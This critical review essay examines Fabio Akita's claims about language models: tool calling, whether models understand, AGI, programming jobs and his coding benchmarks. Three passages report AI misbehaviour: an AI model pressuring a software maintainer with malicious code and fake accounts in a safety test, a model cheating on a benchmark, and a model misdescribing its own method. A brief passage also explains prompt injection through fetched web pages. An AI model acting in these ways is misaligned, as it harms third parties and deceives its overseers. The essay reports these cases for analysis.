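The explanation of tools is the strongest part of *LLM Hello World*. Tiny Qwen starts each session with instructions that list a few commands, including LOAD_FILE for reading a file and FETCH_URL for opening a web page. When the user asks about a page, the model writes FETCH_URL and the address in square brackets. At that point it has only produced text. The program then finds the command, runs a short script to download the page, and adds the contents to the conversation, along with a message in the user's name asking the model to continue. The model writes its answer from this longer text.

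Commercial services work on the same principle. *What can agents actually do?* explains, for example, that when a user asks about the next mayor of New York, OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat products search the web and add the results to the context window. OpenAI announced function calling, a standard way for developers to do this, on 13 June 2023, six days before Akita posted episode 142. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) noted it that day, along with a new model with a 16,000-token context, four times the previous length.

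As Akita says, his parser is primitive. It can't distinguish a command from a sentence that quotes one. When a command succeeds, the code immediately starts a new answer, so it ignores any further commands in the same reply. More seriously, the program labels the downloaded page as a system message, the category it also uses for its own rules, so hostile instructions on a web page could appear to come from the developer. This attack, called prompt injection, also threatens commercial agents, which is one reason they need limits on what they can do without permission.

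He calls the small script that fetches the page an "agent". Most developers would call it a tool and keep "agent" for the whole system, in which a model chooses tools, receives the results and continues until the task is done. His example still explains some puzzling failures. In the tests on AkitaOnRails, Llama 4 Scout wrote its commands in a format that llama.cpp, the program running it, didn't recognise, so they came out as ordinary text and were never carried out.

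Akita says the "secret" of the commercial products is well-tested rules and scripts that supply context. His later results support part of this. He reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 69 to 89 points on his programming test when he replaced the software around it with the loop from Anthropic's Claude Code. Luck may explain some of the difference in a single comparison, but a 20-point gain without any change to the model is hard to dismiss.

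He leaves out the training that teaches models to use tools. Developers reward a model for completing multi-step tasks, so it learns when to call a tool and what to do when a call fails. Akita gave a complete agent program to Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a larger 2024 version of the model in Tiny Qwen, and asked for a web application. It ran for 90 minutes without creating a file. A mismatch in command formats may have contributed, but newer Qwen models of similar size produced recognisable applications in the same tests on AkitaOnRails.

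## Does the mechanism show that these models do not understand?

Knowing that a model writes one token at a time doesn't settle whether it understands anything, because very different calculations can produce the same token. Akita gives good reasons not to infer a mind from a chatbot's fluency, but those reasons don't show what the network has learned.

He never sets the argument out step by step. Put together from *LLM Hello World* and *RANT*, it runs roughly like this:

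1. A language model computes one token after another, from weights that stay fixed while it answers.
2. People readily see a mind in a program that writes fluently, as they did with ELIZA in the 1960s.
3. The understanding that people see in language models is therefore an illusion.

Akita usually denies that the models are intelligent and says less about whether they understand. *Did AI Kill Programmers?*, a post of 8 February 2026, says that a model with the right context does not guarantee complete understanding, only "some understanding". That may just be loose wording, but it fits the evidence better than a flat denial that the models understand.

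Akita's phrase "glorified text generator" is partly a joke about people who know little about AI. In *RANT*, he says they see AI as the ape in *2001: A Space Odyssey* sees the monolith, as a divinity to glorify. His "text generator" is any program that uses probabilities to find a likely next word, including those based on Markov chains, the principle behind the older n-gram models.

He also calls the models "stochastic parrots", a phrase from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) by Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell. They describe a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data, using information about how words combine but "without any reference to meaning". Akita defines a stochastic parrot as something that repeats material by a random or partly random method. This leaves out the part about meaning and is too weak to support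 his conclusion. Someone who tosses a coin to decide which of two poems to recite also fits his definition, and may understand both poems. The 2021 definition does exclude meaning, but applying it to a model assumes what Akita needs to show.

### ELIZA and the Turing test

Akita's claim that ELIZA passed the Turing test is wrong when judges are trying to identify the program. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) used Turing's original design, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a program at the same time and then says which is the person. They recruited 126 students and 158 online workers and analysed 1,023 five-minute games. They gave some models additional instructions to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture.

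| Program | How often judges took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

A judge who can't tell the program from the person will pick the program half the time, so a program needs about 50 percent to pass. Judges picked ELIZA in only 31 of its 133 games. Jones and Bergen's earlier papers, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) and *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), used simpler tests in which each judge talked to a single partner. In both, judges took ELIZA for a person 22 percent of the time, while real people scored 66 and 67 percent.

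Akita's broader point still holds after this correction. One judge in the 2025 experiment chose ELIZA over a real person and explained, "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile." GPT-4o, though far more capable than ELIZA, scored no better, and GPT-4.5 needed the persona to pass reliably. Judges made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent, so a high score is weak evidence of understanding.

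But Akita needs more than that. If a fuel gauge is stuck at full, the driver can't conclude that the tank is empty.

### What happens inside the network

A program that answers 95 to the sum 36 + 59 could have stored the answer or worked it out, and its output would be the same either way. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced this calculation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. One set of internal signals estimated the rough size of the total, another worked out that the last digit was 5, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The model had calculated the answer but described its method incorrectly.

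The classic experiment on internal models is older and used a much simpler network. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network was not given the board or the rules, yet after training on 20 million randomly generated games, nearly all the moves it predicted were legal. The researchers then trained a second program to read the state of each square from the network's internal numbers, with an error rate below 2 percent. When they altered those numbers to flip a disc, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. The network was therefore using a representation of the board to choose its next token.

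A model can also plan ahead while writing one token at a time. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, signals for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". When they put in a signal for "green" instead, the model wrote a line that led up to "green".

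The programmer antirez, who created the database Redis, says the parrot view held that models represent neither the meaning of a prompt nor what they are about to say, and that almost everybody had stopped making such claims by 2025. The couplet is direct evidence that models do represent what they are about to say. Akita still used the parrot label in 2026, but his loose definition of it doesn't commit him to either claim.

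Akita also overstates how well programmers can explain a model's answers. In *AGI or Skynet Isn't Coming Anytime Soon*, he says that any good programmer can load a model, explore every dimension and trace an answer backwards to see why the model gave it. Anyone can read the weights of a downloadable model, but those billions of numbers are hard to interpret. Even with tools built for the purpose, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Akita broadly knows how developers train a model, but that is different from knowing what the model has learned to do.

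None of these experiments shows that a model connects its words to the world. Bender and Koller made this objection in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) with the story of an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. The octopus learns to imitate their messages from the patterns alone. When one of the islanders faces a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

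Othello-GPT, as the small network became known, doesn't answer this objection, because the list of moves determines the whole board position and nothing outside the text matters, which isn't true of ordinary language. But many current models also learn from images, and developers train them on whether their code runs, so they have more information than the octopus did. Whether that is enough depends on what "understanding" requires. If it means keeping track of what a text is about and using that to answer, the experiments show some of it. If it requires experience of the things themselves, the experiments don't show it, but producing output one token at a time doesn't rule it out either.

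Akita spends little time on meaning. His comparison with a spelling corrector rightly separates usefulness from intelligence. But the comparison gets weaker as language models handle more kinds of tasks, because a spelling corrector can't find a bug in an unfamiliar program.

### Is AGI impossible?

The more modest of Akita's two claims about AGI is that nobody can build it with today's technology. In *RANT* he compares building it to a trip to Saturn, which he says isn't practical even though people know what it would take and cost. He acknowledges that a new discovery could change this.

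His main support is an S-shaped curve, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. In *Rant - Will LLMs Evolve Forever?* (May 2025), Akita guesses that language models are at or near the top, as image recognition was by 2018. His image recognition figures are hard to compare because the 84.7 percent for 2012 counts an answer as correct if it is among the program's five best guesses, while the 85 to 88 percent for the years after 2018 counts only the first guess. In *Did AI Kill Programmers?* he adds that every major model still has the design from 2017, that each generation costs more and improves less, and that the useful training text has run out.

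These reasons support a forecast, but in June 2025 Akita called the conclusion "a certainty". The security researcher Carlini (2025) argued for much more doubt in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*. He wouldn't be surprised if language models outdid human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if they only kept getting cheaper and somewhat better.

Akita's stronger claim is that the foundations of computing make it impossible. In *RANT* he says this about the decisions programmers make and promises to return to it, but he doesn't. He gives his argument in the June 2025 post. A language model retrieves information, he says, so to solve any problem at all it would need a causal model of all problems, which would mean knowing every answer beforehand. He calls this "undecidable and non-computable".

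An undecidable problem is one that no program can answer correctly in every case. The standard example is whether a given program will ever stop. If a checker could always tell, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever, and runs forever otherwise. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no perfect checker exists.

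This limit applies to every computer program, so if it ruled out AGI, a new architecture wouldn't help. Yet Akita says in the same post that the missing discovery could come in 2 years or in 20. He also demands too much of AGI, which by his definition has to reason as a human does, because no human can solve every problem. Having a model of a problem also doesn't mean knowing the answers. Chess players who know all the rules, for example, still have to work out their moves.

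His argument about bugs has the same problem. In *Did AI Kill Programmers?* he says that no procedure can guarantee that a program has no bugs. No procedure works for all programs, but mathematicians have proved particular programs correct, and the general limit applies to human reviewers too. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that consciousness isn't computable, which could make humans an exception. Akita mentions this view to show that famous experts disagree, but he doesn't defend it.

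He also says that DeepMind has proved mathematically that language models can't reach AGI, without naming the proof. He may have meant *General agents contain world models* (2025), which Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind had posted that month, or *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), by two of the same researchers. Neither paper proves that language models can't reach AGI.

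"World model" is an ambiguous term, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. Richens and colleagues mean a model that predicts what each action will do, which is more than the picture of the current board in Othello-GPT. They consider an agent that can pursue goals of up to n steps and whose success rate is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. An observer gives it a series of either-or goals. Each choice indicates which outcome the agent is better placed to bring about, and from the choices the observer can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

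√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible one, the probability inferred from the agent's choices is off by at most 0.1 if the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, and by at most 0.01 if it can handle 10,001. An agent that is good at long tasks must therefore have learned a model of how its environment works, whatever its architecture. The choices of agents that pursue only immediate goals reveal no such model.

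The proof assumes a finite environment that the agent can see completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to cases with incomplete information and randomness. Neither paper shows that language models can't learn a world model, which Akita's argument would need. If anything, the theorem weakens his argument, because it implies that a text generator able to carry out long and varied tasks would have to contain a world model.

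A result from 2026 is a more direct test of what he says about discovery. In *Did AI Kill Programmers?* he writes that everything language models can do already exists or used to exist, and that they won't contribute to cutting-edge research. He dismissed a C compiler written by Claude because an established one was there to copy. Three months later, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. The question is how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and two equilateral triangles joined along a side give five. Erdős expected the maximum to grow only slightly faster than n, more slowly than n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε above zero. The disproof means that for some such ε this fails for arbitrarily large n. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according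 to The Decoder (May 2026), in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*

There was no existing disproof to copy, so Akita's claim about research was wrong. He could reply that the model only recombined known techniques, but human mathematicians mostly do that too. The result doesn't amount to AGI by his definition, because one proof doesn't show that a system decides for itself what to do or improves on its own. His modest claim could therefore still be true, though he has lost one of his reasons for it. The result doesn't contradict any theorem about undecidable problems, but those theorems matter little here, because a system that can't solve every problem may still solve a famous one.

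### Programmers' jobs

Akita denies making the claim people attribute to him, that AI would replace no programmers. He says he claimed only that it would never replace "programmers LIKE ME". He expects it to replace programmers who do a lot of repetitive work, especially on the visible parts of websites. Experienced programmers will still have to specify the work, review the code and find the bugs that the model misses.

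The prediction is hard to test, because anyone who loses a job to AI can be called a bad programmer afterward. Akita doesn't claim to know how juniors will become seniors if models take over the work they used to learn from, but he still tells companies to keep hiring juniors.

### Does harm require understanding?

In *RANT*, Akita calls the controversies about AIs planning to kill their owner "fanfics". He is right to object when people treat such a story as proof of a hidden will, but a program doesn't need a will, or any understanding, to do damage once other software carries out the commands it writes. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute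 says no harm resulted, but when it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

Akita's practical advice already takes this kind of risk into account. In *Did AI Kill Programmers?* he warns that not every agent program isolates the commands it runs from the rest of the computer. In August 2026 he also threw out a run by Gemini 3.7 Flash in his own tests because the model had cheated.

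### What he changed his mind about

In May 2025 Akita wrote that none of the leading models satisfied him and that he rejected more of their code than he accepted. He had given them a five-file project. Given the same files and prompts each time, Gemini 2.5 managed the tasks on the first attempt, broke the main code on the second and did somewhat better on the third.

Akita's view changed in early 2026, and his posts from that time aren't entirely consistent. On February 8 he wrote that a good senior programmer has to evaluate each step of a model's work. On February 24 he wrote in *RANT* that he no longer checked every step himself. He still reviews the results, so the posts may differ partly in emphasis.

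From April he tested the models systematically by having each one build a chat application in Ruby on Rails and scoring the finished project out of 100. By late July, 16 of the 41 entries in AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmark* were in his top tier, with scores from 83 to 95. Claude Opus 5 shared first place after working for 39 minutes and writing 121 tests.

The ranking is less precise than it looks. Akita cut an earlier Claude model's score from 97 to 87 after finding a bug he had missed that sent every message to the language model twice. An error of that size would rearrange most of the top tier. The entries also ran in different agent programs. Akita says readers should treat scores above 90 as a group.

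He has since made the test harder. AkitaOnRails' *New LLM Benchmark* (2026) describes a version with three phases and fourteen goals. In September he started again with an application in which he had planted real security flaws, and ranked the models by how vigilant they were. He spent more than $4,000 on it in nine days.

A separate Rails test supports his more favourable view. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs and solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once. That works out at three runs per task, so the results depend somewhat less on luck than they would with a single run.

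Akita has kept both his conclusion on AGI and his view that progress is close to a ceiling. In February 2026 he expected models to become only somewhat faster and make slightly fewer errors. In August, new versions of two DeepSeek models scored about ten points higher on his test, and Qwen 3.8 Max rose from 51 to 92. These look like larger gains than he expected, but ten points is no more than the correction he had made to the Claude score, and he says Qwen improved because it stopped inventing functions for RubyLLM, the library the test depends on.
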